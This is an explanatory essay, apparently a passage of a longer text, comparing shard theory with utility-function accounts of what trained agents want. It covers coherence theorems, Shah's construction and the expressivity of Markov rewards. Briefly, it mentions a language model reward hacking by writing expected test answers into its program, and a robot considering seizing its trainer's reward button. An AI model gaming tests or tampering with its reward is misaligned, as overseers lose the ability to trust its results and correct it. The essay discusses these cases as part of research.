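# Shards and utility functions as accounts of what a learned agent wants

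## The two accounts and what each one claims

Shard theory is a hypothesis about what a learning agent comes to want. It holds that training leaves the agent with many influences on its decisions, called shards, each of which becomes active in situations like those in which training strengthened it. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, researchers in AI alignment (the attempt to give AI systems the aims their makers intend), proposed it in 2022. In an older account, from economics and philosophy, a capable agent ranks all possible results on a single numerical scale, its utility function, and picks the action whose results score highest on average. Whether the two accounts conflict depends a lot on what it means to say that an agent "has" a utility function, and people have meant several things by that. Shard theory also combines claims that could be true or false separately.

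### Learning from reward

At each step, a reinforcement learner receives an observation and takes an action, and it sometimes receives a number called the reward. For example, a robot learning to tidy a room sees a wrapper and drops it in the bin, and its trainer presses a button that gives it one point. The robot's history is the full sequence of what it has observed and done. Its policy is the rule, deterministic or random, that it uses to pick its next action based on that history. An outcome is a result in the world, described without the actions or cues that led to it, such as the wrapper being in the bin.

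Learning means changing the policy. The algorithm identifies the computations that seem to have contributed to the reward, a step called credit assignment, and makes them more likely to run again in similar circumstances. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and learning makes small changes to its numerical weights.

Engineers usually describe the aim of training as finding a policy with the highest expected total reward. That total is a score for a sequence of events, and the training algorithm, which is outside the network, uses it to change the network. This doesn't imply that the network contains the score or uses it to choose actions.

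### Expected utility

The expected utility of an action is a weighted average. Take each outcome o that action A might lead to, multiply its utility by its probability given A, and add up:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with an umbrella to carry is worth 5 to her, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella gives her 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, she ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella is now better, by 4.4 to 4. So when the weather is uncertain, her choice depends on the sizes of the gaps between the utilities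 as well as on how she ranks the outcomes.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to use an agent's preferences among lotteries to measure how strongly it prefers one outcome to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates this with holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She can have either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is raised until she no longer cares which she gets. If she stops caring when the chance reaches three quarters, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1.

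Their theorem concerns an agent with preferences over all the lotteries on some finite set of outcomes, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries. It has four assumptions:

1. Completeness. The agent can compare any two lotteries, if only to find them equally good.
2. Transitivity. If it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
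3. Continuity. If B lies between A and C, then at some probability a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B for certain.
4. Independence. If it likes B at least as much as A, then it still does when each becomes one prize in a gamble, with the same odds and the same alternative prize C in both.

People accept a small risk of death when they cross the road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which suggests that continuity can hold even when A is death and C is a gain of ten dollars. An agent meets all four conditions if and only if some function U assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected U. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, like a temperature scale.

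The mathematician builds the utility function U from the agent's preferences, and the theorem doesn't require the agent to calculate U. Whether those preferences are complete depends on what "preference" means. Most philosophers take it to mean a judgement that one thing is better than another, and an agent may have no such judgement about many pairs. If it means whatever the agent picks, completeness is automatic, because the agent has to pick something. That reading is always tempting with a neural network, because its choices are the easiest thing to observe.

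Philosophers defend some of the conditions by showing that violating them is self-defeating. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C will trade A for B, trade B for C, and then pay a little to trade C for A, ending up with what they started with but less money. Alignment researchers use the term "coherence theorems" for results that connect this kind of coherence to expected utility.

### How a shard grows

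Introducing Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023), Daniel Filan described shard theory as a perspective that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. *Shard Theory*, a sequence of online essays by Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022), starts with humans, the only general intelligences known to have acquired human values. The central essay, by Pope and Turner, uses the example of a baby and a pouch of juice.

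The genome gives a baby a reward circuit that responds to sugar on the tongue. Suppose the baby grabs a juice pouch in front of it and drinks. The reward strengthens the computations that led to the drink, including something like "if there is juice in front of me, grab it". At this stage the behaviour is a reflex. Meanwhile, the brain is learning to predict its own sensory input, and so it builds a model of the world in which juice can be behind the baby and out of sight. One day the baby turns round, sees the pouch, and grabs it and drinks by the same reflex. The reward now strengthens both the turning and the grabbing, and ties them to the thought that the juice is behind. After many such episodes, the baby has a learned influence on its behaviour that works in a wide range of situations and draws on the world model. Pope and Turner call this influence a juice shard.

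Planning also develops piece by piece. A fragment such as "if this movement would bring a juice pouch into view, make it" is already a tiny planner, and reward strengthens it for the same reason it strengthened the grabbing. By then other shards have formed, because the reward circuitry responds to more than sugar. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers reward, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it (telling a joke, deciding to meet), and a friendship shard forms.

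When several shards are active at once, the person still has to settle on one plan. Pope and Turner describe this process as bidding, where a bid is a shard's contribution for or against a plan. The juice shard bids for plans that end in juice according to the world model, and perhaps against plans that do not. Bidding is a metaphor for a mechanical process in which the shard fires in the way that used to make juice-getting plans more likely. How strongly it fires depends on the context, meaning all the inputs that reach it, including internal ones such as other thoughts.

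In *Shard Theory: An Overview*, written as part of a research programme on the theory, David Udell argues that a learner forms many shards rather than one because the brain's hard-wired credit assignment is probably crude. It might strengthen every computation that ran in the last thirty seconds except those already running before that. Many computations will qualify each time a baby gets a lollipop into its mouth. Those that produce random twitches fade because they do not reliably lead to more lollipops, while those that help even a little become established. The learner ends up with many stand-ins for reward. The argument depends heavily on credit assignment being crude, and Udell concedes that shard theory has no good account of how people get better at it as they grow older. Turner replied that he wished he knew.

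### Executing shards and maximizing reward

If agents form like this, they execute their shards and do not in general try to maximize reward. Turner argued this in a 2022 essay on his website, TurnTrout. Suppose someone goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the first bite, such as that the shop is nearby and that it will be fun to see everyone. None of these thoughts is about reward, so the person need not come to desire reward. Or suppose the tidying robot has learned that the trainer's button changes its policy, and it considers a plan to seize the button. It weighs the plan using the computations that training strengthened, which concern trash, and pressing the button puts no trash away. A robot with some foresight might even predict that pressing the button would turn it into something that no longer tidies.

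Turner counts an agent as a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward. This definition is useful because it can be applied without looking inside the agent. Turner limits his claim to algorithms that strengthen rewarded behaviour directly, without planning in a model of the environment. In 2025 he added that he had overlooked the effect of pretraining: a language model may be able to think about reward before any reinforcement learning begins, and training may then strengthen those thoughts. The writer gwern has argued against him that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and their dispute prompted the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*. Many people also cite "reward hacking" against him, as when a language model writes the expected answers to a test into its program. In a later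 post on TurnTrout, Turner replies that this is an unintended solution to the task, which differs from seeking reward for its own sake.

This dispute has limited bearing on the comparison with utility functions, because an agent that does not maximize reward may still maximize something else. A robot that ranks all futures by how much trash is in the bins, and acts on that ranking, clearly has a utility function, even though reward does not appear in it.

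### Juice in the kitchen, a friend in the garden

A small formula makes the shard account easier to compare with expected utility. It is a simplification, and Pope and Turner do not propose it. Let the score of option a in context c be

score(a, c) = Σ gᵢ(c) × vᵢ(a)

where the sum runs over the shards i. The number gᵢ(c) is how strongly the context activates shard i, and vᵢ(a) is how far that shard favours the option. Their product is the shard's bid. The agent picks the option with the highest score.

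For example, an agent with two shards might choose between drinking juice and visiting a friend. The juice shard values drinking juice at 1 and visiting the friend at 0, while the friend shard values juice at 0 and the visit at 1.

| Context | Juice shard's activation | Friend shard's activation | Score of juice | Score of friend | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Juice |
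| Garden | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Friend |

Within either room, the score behaves just like a utility, but the ranking flips between the rooms. No single pair of numbers for "drinks juice" and "sees friend" can account for both choices, because juice would need the higher number in the kitchen and the lower one in the garden.

The formula leaves out a lot, including learning, and its shards respond only to where the agent is, not to where it is going. It therefore can't account for Udell's example of a drinker who stays away from bars, in which the drinker's other shards, while they are in control, avoid a place where the alcohol shard would take over. The formula also doesn't determine which room the agent would rather be in. An agent standing in the doorway is in a third context with its own activations, which the table doesn't include, so comparing the 0.8 for juice in the kitchen with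 the 0.6 for the friend in the garden doesn't show that the agent prefers the kitchen.

### What counts as an outcome

The flip is easy to remove by including the location in each outcome. One fixed utility function then fits both choices if it assigns 0.8 to "juice in the kitchen", 0.3 to "friend in the kitchen", 0.2 to "juice in the garden" and 0.6 to "friend in the garden".

Decision theorists have respectable reasons for including context in the description of an outcome, though it may look like cheating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racquet before an outing with friends. "I have a bathing suit" is a poor description of an outcome, because its value depends on whether the friends go to the beach or to the tennis courts. "I bring a bathing suit to the beach" is better. The philosopher John Broome holds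 that if the context changes how the agent perceives an option, the option's description should include that context, and if it doesn't, the agent's ranking should stay the same. It can be hard to tell which case applies. A bathing suit is less useful on a tennis court, but juice is the same drink in the garden as in the kitchen, and one may well suspect that the room was added to the description only to save the theory.

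Udell had defined a utility function as an ordering over possible worlds, and Turner thought this assumed far too much. He wrote that coherence theorems require an agent to be coherent over lotteries on outcomes but do not specify what the outcomes are. They could be states of the world, whole histories of the universe, or something else, and he thinks people often go wrong by overlooking this.

He is right about the theorem, which starts from a set of outcomes and leaves the choice of set to whoever applies it. So "utility function" can mean two different things. A utility function over outcomes depends only on results in the world, while one over histories may depend on everything the agent has seen and done, including which room it was in and which option it took. The kitchen-and-garden agent has no utility function over the plain outcomes "juice" and "friend". It does have one over histories,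 but so does every agent, because any behaviour fits some utility function over histories.

### Three things "it has a utility function" can mean

In the weakest sense, an agent has a utility function if its choices are the ones that maximizing some function would produce. This redescribes the agent's behaviour, whatever mechanism produces it.

In a stronger sense, saying that an agent has a utility function means that an observer could watch it for a while, write down a simple, fixed function over outcomes, and use that function to predict the agent's choices in situations nobody has yet tried. Such an agent will usually be goal-directed, meaning that it steers towards certain outcomes across many circumstances and changes its actions when the old ones would no longer work.

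The mechanistic claim is that some process inside the agent scores outcomes with a utility function and governs what the agent does.

An example with three couriers may help distinguish these claims. Ana reads the estimated time for each route from a device and takes the quickest. Bo has memorized the quickest routes to his hundred regular addresses, which he learned from a colleague. At those addresses, both couriers' choices can be described as minimizing travel time. At an address neither has visited, travel time still predicts Ana's route but may not predict Bo's. Of these two couriers, only Ana has anything in her van that scores routes. Cem has the same device as Ana, but on Fridays he ignores it and drives past his sister's café. His van contains a scoring mechanism, but travel time alone does not predict where he goes.

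Philosophers have long argued about the step from the weakest meaning to the stronger ones. One common argument for expected utility theory needs a premise that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls the Reality Condition: if one can represent a person as having certain utilities and degrees of belief, then she really has them. Jean Hampton, Lyle Zynda, and Christopher Meacham with Jonathan Weisberg have objected that being representable by a utility function is not the same as having one. A theorist who can represent someone as maximizing expected utility can also represent her as failing to maximize it, by assigning her degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Something besides her preferences has to favour one representation over the other. For an artificial network, that could be its inner workings or its behaviour in new situations.

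Whether the two-shard agent has a utility function depends on which meaning is used. A utility function can represent its choices if the room is counted as part of the outcome. No simple function over plain outcomes predicts what it will do in a hallway, because that depends on how strongly a hallway activates each shard. The agent's mechanism does calculate scores, but the weights change from room to room. Each vᵢ is a small, fixed scoring function, so one could reasonably say that the agent contains two utility functions and that the room sets the weight of each. Udell takes a similar view, calling shards "what utility functions look like for bounded trained agents" and arguing that an ordering over all possible worlds would never fit in a brain, whereas a handful of terms might.

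### What the shard account claims

Shard theory makes three claims. The first is that an agent's shards come from its particular history of reinforcement. The second is that the network contains partly separate computations, which the context switches on and which combine through something like bidding. The third is that what the agent pursues will shift with cues like those present when training strengthened the relevant shard.

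Shard theory's claims about behaviour, mechanism and origin can be true or false separately. A child who wants juice in the kitchen and company in the garden behaves as the theory predicts, but the pattern might be innate or copied from a brother. It might also come from a single fixed utility function and a belief that the juice in the garden is warm. A long record of reinforcement could in principle produce one planner with one goal. Observing that the child's choices change with the setting tests only the claim about behaviour. Testing the claim about mechanism requires examining the network's internals, and testing the claim about origin requires training several agents differently and comparing them.

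Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, has complained that shard theory is not a theory at all, and it has so much freedom that it might seem able to explain anything. Turner insists that it can't explain just any behaviour, because a shard becomes active only in contexts related to its past reinforcement. His example is the experiments in which people obey cruel orders. They obey an authoritative man in a lab coat, and a bright blue painting or a dog would not have the same effect. On his account, the man activates shards for deference and for keeping the social peace, because those shards got most of their reinforcement in situations like this one. If ordinary people became especially deferential around chihuahuas, that would count against shard theory.

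This example shows that the theory rules something out, but it is weak evidence for the theory, because the lab coat's effect was already known and rival accounts explain it easily. A person with one fixed utility function may believe that a man in a lab coat knows what he is doing, and she won't believe that of a chihuahua. The two explanations would differ over someone who defers to the coat even when she knows that the man wearing it is an actor. Even then, predicting how far she should defer would require her record of reinforcement, which no one has for a human being, though an experimenter can determine it for an artificial agent.

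## Proofs about which behaviour a utility function can represent

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, argued that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Some of his colleagues had reasoned that a very intelligent AI system would have to maximize expected utility, and concluded that it would pursue goals dangerously. Shah pointed out that a robot that only twitches also maximizes expected utility for a suitably chosen function, so their conclusion needs another premise. If his claim is right, one can redescribe any collection of shards as a utility maximizer. The claim holds for every deterministic policy if the utility function may depend on the whole history. It fails for policies that randomize, and it fails for most policies if the utility function may depend only on outcomes.

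### Counting the steps that match

A utility function that assigns zero to every history makes every policy optimal, because all policies score the same. To rule out such trivial representations, a utility function should count as representing a policy only if that policy is uniquely optimal.

Suppose an agent acts for T steps. At step t it has a history hₜ, which includes its latest observation, and it takes an action aₜ. A deterministic policy π assigns one action π(hₜ) to every possible history, including histories that the agent would never bring about itself. The environment is any rule, possibly random, that produces the next observation from what has happened so far. Shah's utility function gives one point for every step at which the agent does what the policy prescribes:

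U(history) = number of steps t at which aₜ = π(hₜ)

After every history and in every environment, the action that π prescribes is the only one that maximizes the expected value of U. To prove this, suppose the agent reaches step t with k points, which it can't lose. Including the present step, n = T − t + 1 steps remain, and each can add at most one point. If the agent follows π from here on, it earns a point at every step whatever the environment does, and finishes with k + n. If it takes any other action now, it gets nothing for this step and at most n − 1 points afterwards, so it finishes with at most k + n − 1. The prescribed action is therefore better than any other by exactly one point.

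If the agent never stops, the totals are infinite and missing one point doesn't change them. Multiplying the point for step t by δᵗ, for some δ between 0 and 1, keeps the total finite, and the same argument works with a gap of δᵗ.

A different problem arises if the agent's actions can end the episode. Suppose the policy is to work for two steps of a possible ten and switch off at the third. Following it earns three points. An agent that ignores the switch at step three loses one point but can match the policy on the seven remaining steps, for a total of nine. Subtracting a point for each mismatch, instead of adding one for each match, fixes this. The policy then always scores zero, any departure from it scores less, and prolonging the episode brings no advantage. When the number of steps T is fixed, the two versions differ only by that constant.

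The agent with a juice shard and a friend shard is a simple test case. Suppose it spends the morning in the kitchen and the afternoon in the garden, and has the same two options in both places.

| Kitchen | Garden | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Juice | Friend | 2 |
| Juice | Juice | 1 |
| Friend | Friend | 1 |
| Friend | Juice | 0 |

Its actual behaviour, juice and then friend, is the only way to get two points.

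A cruder utility function, which assigns 1 to the histories that the policy would produce and 0 to all others, also makes the policy the best one at the start of the day. But suppose the agent slips in the morning and visits the friend. The history will now score 0 whatever happens in the garden, so a maximizer of the crude function has no reason to prefer either option in the afternoon. The two-shard agent would still visit the friend then, because the garden activates the friend shard regardless of what happened in the kitchen. A maximizer of the function that counts matches would also visit the friend, because the visit is still worth a point.

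The function that counts matches also accounts for the choice of room. An agent that maximized the earlier utility function's four numbers would go to the kitchen whenever it could choose, because the best option there is worth 0.8 and the best option in the garden only 0.6. The shard agent might choose the garden instead. The counting function gives it a point for doing what its policy prescribes in the doorway, whichever room that leads to, and it can then earn one more point in either room.

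The proof doesn't depend on how the agent works. Any number of shards will produce a deterministic policy, as long as their activations depend only on what the agent has observed and done, and a fixed rule breaks ties. This holds even if the shards change as the agent learns, because the history also determines those changes. A deterministic agent made of shards therefore always maximizes some utility function over histories.

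### When utility depends only on outcomes

The two-shard agent's ranking of "juice" and "friend" flips between the rooms, so no fixed pair of utilities for them makes both of its choices strictly best. Equal utilities would permit both choices, but they would also permit drinking juice in the garden.

That conclusion assumes that reaching for the juice is equally likely to succeed in both rooms, and that visiting the friend is too. Without that assumption, a fixed utility function can produce the flip. Let juice be worth 1 and the friend 0.5. Suppose the pouches in the garden are usually empty, so that reaching for one yields juice three times in ten. Then reaching for juice is the better choice in the kitchen, by 1 to 0.5, and visiting the friend is the better choice in the garden, by 0.5 to 0.3. So we can't conclude that an agent has no utility function over outcomes without knowing what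 it expects its actions to achieve.

With ten rooms and two options in each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic policies that depend only on the room. When the actions succeed in every room, utility functions over the two outcomes can represent only two of these policies, "always juice" and "always friend", while utility functions over histories can represent all of them.

People who write about AI often mean a utility function over states of the world, where a state is a snapshot at one moment. How much this rules out depends on what the snapshot contains. If it includes a complete recording of the agent's day, the final state determines the whole history and counting matches works as before. If the snapshot is coarse, two actions that leave the world in the same state must be equally good, so an agent that insists on picking up the juice with its left hand has no utility function of this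 kind. Critics told Shah that they had meant utility over states all along. He seems right to have doubted that this would rescue their argument unless the states recorded only the sort of features people care about, and to have noted that this restriction would be an extra assumption that does not follow from any theorem.

### Policies that randomize

Suppose the two-shard agent picks each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of the option's score, instead of always taking the option with the highest score. This rule is called softmax, and language models usually use it to pick their words. In the kitchen the scores are 0.8 and 0.3, so the agent drinks juice about 62 per cent of the time and visits the friend about 38 per cent.

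No utility function makes this the unique best policy. Let Q(juice) and Q(friend) be the expected utilities of the two options, assuming the best possible choices afterwards. An agent that takes juice with probability p gets at most

p × Q(juice) + (1 − p) × Q(friend)

This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the larger of the two numbers. If Q(juice) is larger, always taking juice is better than mixing. If the two are equal, mixing is exactly as good as always taking juice, and a fair coin would do as well as odds of 62 to 38. The same argument applies at every history where a policy gives more than one action a positive probability. Maximizing expected utility can therefore at most permit a mixture, without explaining its odds.

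This affects Shah's own example. When commenters asked how the twitching robot worked, he settled on a random number generator connected to the motors. If the random numbers count as part of what the robot observes, its policy is deterministic, since each number leads to one twitch, and the function that counts matches represents it. The same is true of a program that samples with a pseudorandom generator, if the generator's starting value is part of the history. If the random numbers are not part of the history, every utility function that permits the robot's twitching also permits some robot that doesn't randomize at all.

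There is a way to make a random policy the unique optimum, but it requires a different kind of objective. Let π(a given h) be the probability with which the original policy takes action a after history h, and let ρ be any candidate policy. Give the candidate a reward of log π(a given h) for each action it takes, and add a bonus equal to the entropy of its choice, −Σ ρ(a given h) log ρ(a given h). Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when the agent is certain to take one action, and highest when all the actions are equally likely. At a single history the objective is

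Σ ρ log π − Σ ρ log ρ = −Σ ρ log(ρ/π)

The sum on the right, without its minus sign, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of ρ from π, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are identical, so the candidate scores zero if its probabilities match π's and less than zero otherwise. Over many steps, the total is minus the expected sum of the divergences at the histories the candidate reaches, and π is again the only policy that scores zero from every starting point.

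The numbers for the kitchen, using natural logarithms, are as follows.

| Candidate policy | Expected reward | Entropy bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always juice | −0.47 | 0 | −0.47 |
| Always friend | −0.97 | 0 | −0.97 |
| Even odds | −0.72 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Juice 62 per cent of the time | −0.66 | 0.66 | 0 |

Without the bonus, always taking juice would be the best policy. The bonus makes the 62–38 mixture better than either option alone, so the objective is no longer expected utility, under which a lottery is never better than its best prize. The bonus depends on the probabilities with which the agent chose, which can't be worked out from a history in which it drank juice in the morning and saw the friend in the afternoon.

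Adding an entropy bonus to the shard scores also yields softmax in each room, so the scores themselves could serve as the reward for one isolated choice. If the agent can also choose between the rooms, however, this objective favours the kitchen, because the best total available in a room is log Σ exp(score), about 1.27 in the kitchen and 1.11 in the garden. Taking log π as the reward subtracts this quantity from the scores and removes the preference for the kitchen.

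Reinforcement learning researchers call objectives of this kind "regularised". *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective by which rankings of policies each can produce. It proves that regularised objectives can express a task that several prominent alternatives cannot, and that those alternatives can express tasks that regularised objectives cannot. The entropy bonus therefore changes what an objective can represent, rather than restating expected utility in another notation. The comparison also includes arbitrary functions from histories to numbers, the kind Shah's argument uses. These can capture a great deal, but the paper describes them as generally intractable to optimise.

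### Rewards that depend on the current state

Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which is much narrower than a utility function over histories because it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. The agent adds up these rewards over time, usually giving later ones less weight.

A Markov reward can represent any single deterministic policy that depends only on the state. The reward is one when the agent takes the action the policy prescribes in that state, and zero otherwise. The proof is the same as before, with states in place of histories. The kitchen-and-garden agent is an easy case because the room is part of the state.

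Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found one exception, which arises because they judge policies by the total reward a learning agent can expect from its starting state. In one of their examples, the agent starts in the left of two states, and the designer wants a policy that keeps it there for ever but also specifies an action for the right state. No reward function can make this policy better than a policy that differs only in the right state, because the agent never gets there. The exception disappears if the test is whether the policy's action in each state is the best one there, including in states the agent never reaches.

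A reward function can also fail to capture what Alice wants when she would accept any of several policies. Abel and colleagues define such a task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward function captures the task if all the acceptable policies tie for the highest expected total reward and every other policy does worse. Their central example has two states with two actions each, and the only acceptable policies take different actions in the two states, a pattern called "exclusive or", or XOR.

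In terms of the kitchen and the garden, Alice wants Bob to vary his day. Juice and then friend is fine, and so is friend and then juice, but he must not do the same thing twice. Suppose he visits the kitchen and then the garden, whatever he does. Write K for the rewards in the kitchen and G for those in the garden, with any discount already applied. The two acceptable policies have the totals

K(juice) + G(friend) and K(friend) + G(juice)

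and the two unacceptable ones have the totals

K(juice) + G(juice) and K(friend) + G(friend)

The two acceptable totals have the same sum as the two unacceptable ones, since each pair includes all four rewards once. If both acceptable totals were larger than both unacceptable ones, the acceptable pair would have a larger sum. So no choice of rewards captures the task, even if Alice lets the two acceptable policies have different totals.

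Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount, or how actions move Bob between the two states, doesn't help. With Markov rewards, whether an action is best in one state doesn't depend on which of the best actions Bob takes in the other. To make both acceptable policies optimal, Alice has to make juice and friend equally good wherever the choice matters, which makes at least one of the repetitive policies optimal too.

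Each acceptable policy has its own Markov reward, but no single Markov reward can produce an agent that wants variety and doesn't care about the order. Shards could easily produce such an agent. If drinking juice weakens the juice shard for a few hours, the agent will want company after juice and juice after company. Its choice in the garden then depends on what it did in the kitchen, so a reward based on the room alone isn't enough. Including the agent's thirst in the state may remove the difficulty, because the reward can then depend on it. What a reward can represent depends on what the state includes, just as it depended earlier on what the outcome included.

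Inexpressible tasks are not rare in small environments. In environments that typically had four states and three actions, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, and used their own algorithm to decide whether a Markov reward could capture each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and the proportion that had one fell as the policies in a set became less similar. They warn that trends like this may be specific to the environments they chose. They also prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function works in all of them. The utility function that counts matches does not have this limitation, because its definition does not refer to the environment.

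Either of two small additions, memory or a second reward, solves the XOR case. A reward machine, one of the formalisms that Subramani and colleagues compare, tracks which of a finite number of conditions currently holds and changes the reward function accordingly. Here it needs to store only what Bob did in the kitchen, so that it can reward the other option in the garden. With two rewards, one counts drinks of juice and the other counts visits to the friend, and a policy passes if its expected score is at least one on each. The only deterministic policies that pass are the two varied ones. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves more generally that, for any set of deterministic policies, some set of several Markov rewards can characterize it. The two rewards are a little like a pair of shards with separate demands, but a policy must meet a minimum on each reward,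 whereas shards' bids are added up. These minimums also allow a policy that tosses a coin in each room, which averages one drink and one visit but repeats the same option half the time.

### From preferences over histories to a reward

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out to find the exact conditions under which this is true. They start with an agent's or designer's preferences among probability distributions over finite histories. They rank one policy at least as high as another if, from some length onwards, the histories it produces are at least as good as the other's.

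If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), there is a utility function u over histories. A reward then follows at once. Let the reward for a step be the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far:

r(step, given h) = u(h followed by the step) − u(h)

These rewards sum to u plus a constant, because the intermediate terms cancel. But each reward may depend on the entire history, so computing it may require a complete memory of the past.

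A Markov reward requires a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Take any step t and any two continuations A and B. Putting t in front of both may shrink the difference between them by some factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, but it may not change the difference in any other way:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

When γ(t) is 1, the condition has a simple interpretation. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two histories the agent will live through, and one of the histories is to have an extra step added at the front. The agent must not mind which one gets it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if the utility has the form

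u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

with a reward r that depends only on the step itself. The discount comes from the preferences, so it may differ from step to step.

They trace the XOR failure to the fifth condition, which the kitchen and garden example can be used to check. Let A be seeing the friend in the garden and B drinking juice there. If the day began with juice, A is better, which requires u(A) > u(B), but if it began with the friend, B is better, which requires u(B) > u(A). No discount can reconcile the two, because a discount is never negative. The example of the state that Bob never reaches instead violates their assumption that two policies producing the same histories rank equally.

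The same condition determines when the function that counts matches reduces to a Markov reward. If the policy depends only on the latest observation, adding a step at the front doesn't change which later actions are matches, so the condition holds with γ equal to 1. If the policy depends on earlier events, adding a step can turn a match into a mismatch, which changes the sign of the difference between two continuations and violates the condition. A reward for each step can therefore represent an agent whose shards respond only to the present scene, but if the shards also respond to earlier events, the representation requires a richer state or a utility function over histories.

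### Which counterfactuals matter

A critic later told Shah that his construction works less well once one specifies everything the system would do in circumstances that didn't arise. Shah agreed that expected utility maximization is not an empty claim if one knows this counterfactual behaviour, but thought his main point still held. Whether he needed to concede anything depends on which counterfactuals the critic meant.

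Some of these questions are about what the agent would have done in other histories, such as if it had rained, if the friend had been away, or if it had slipped in the morning. A policy contains the answers because it assigns an action to every history, and the utility function that counts how many actions match the policy makes each of those actions uniquely best. Someone who knew all the answers for a deterministic agent would still find nothing that conflicts with maximizing utility over histories. On this reading, Shah conceded more than he had to.

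The critic is right, however, about choices between lotteries over fixed outcomes. Bowling and colleagues give an example with a constrained goal, and a version with only two outcomes also works. Suppose a delivery robot has to be as fast as possible on average while keeping its average safety score at or above zero. A quick trip scores 1 for speed and −1 for safety, and a slow trip scores 0 for speed and 1 for safety. The robot prefers an even chance of each to a certain quick trip, because the certain quick trip breaks the safety rule. It also prefers the even chance to a lottery with a one-in-four chance of a quick trip, because that lottery is slower on average than the safety rule requires.

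No utilities for "quick" and "slow" fit both preferences. If quick is worth at least as much as slow, a certain quick trip is at least as good as an even chance of one. If slow is worth more, the lottery with fewer quick trips is better. The robot's preferences violate independence, and anyone can discover this by offering it these lotteries, as long as a quick trip counts as the same outcome in each.

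This test no longer works once outcomes can be whole histories. The offer and the robot's answer are then part of the outcome, and the utility function can assign a point to "was offered the even chance and took it". Independence still restricts preferences among lotteries whose prizes are whole histories, but an experimenter can't offer such lotteries, because those histories include choices the robot hasn't made yet.

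## What a utility function over histories explains and predicts

Every deterministic agent maximizes some utility function over histories, so we learn nothing about a particular agent by finding out that it does. A utility function can still be useful if it describes many choices much more briefly than a list would, or if it implies something about choices that nobody has observed yet. Utility functions over outcomes often do both, but a utility function over histories does neither unless something restricts its form.

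### Shorter descriptions of choices

Shah has suggested reading the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a result about compact description. A full record of which option an agent picks from each pair of N options has N(N − 1)/2 entries. If the agent's choices are transitive and it has no ties, a ranking of the N options contains the same information. For 100 options, the record takes 4,950 bits and the ranking about 525. Lotteries over the options make the difference far greater, because there are infinitely many of them even when N is small. If the agent meets the theorem's four conditions, N numbers are enough to work out its choice between any two lotteries.

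The utility function that counts matches with the policy is slightly longer than the policy alone, because it has to include the whole policy and an instruction to count matches. Similarly, a program that predicts Shah's twitching robot by printing "twitch" repeatedly is shorter than one that simulates the world, compares all possible movements and finds that twitching scores highest. One of Shah's critics therefore proposed calling a system goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as a maximizer. Most people predict a chess program best by asking which move would help it win, but nobody predicts a bottle cap that way. Shah replied that many of his relatives predict their laptops best by treating them as having goals, which depends more on what his relatives know than on the laptops. The length of the shortest predictive program depends less on the observer, though it still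 depends on the programming language.

The agent with a juice shard and a friend shard falls between the chess program and the twitching robot. Suppose it has 50 options in each of ten rooms. The scoring formula, Σ gᵢ(c) × vᵢ(a), needs two activations for each room and two values for each option, which makes 120 numbers. A utility function that assigns a separate value to each option in each room needs 500. A record of the agent's choices from every pair of options in every room has 12,250 entries. A utility function over the options alone needs only 50, but it gets some choices wrong whenever the ranking differs between rooms.

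So the shard formula can summarize such an agent better than the utility function that redescribes it, but only if a few shards account for many rooms. If fitting the ten rooms took nine shards, the formula would need 540 numbers and be longer than the room-by-room utility function.

### Finer descriptions of outcomes

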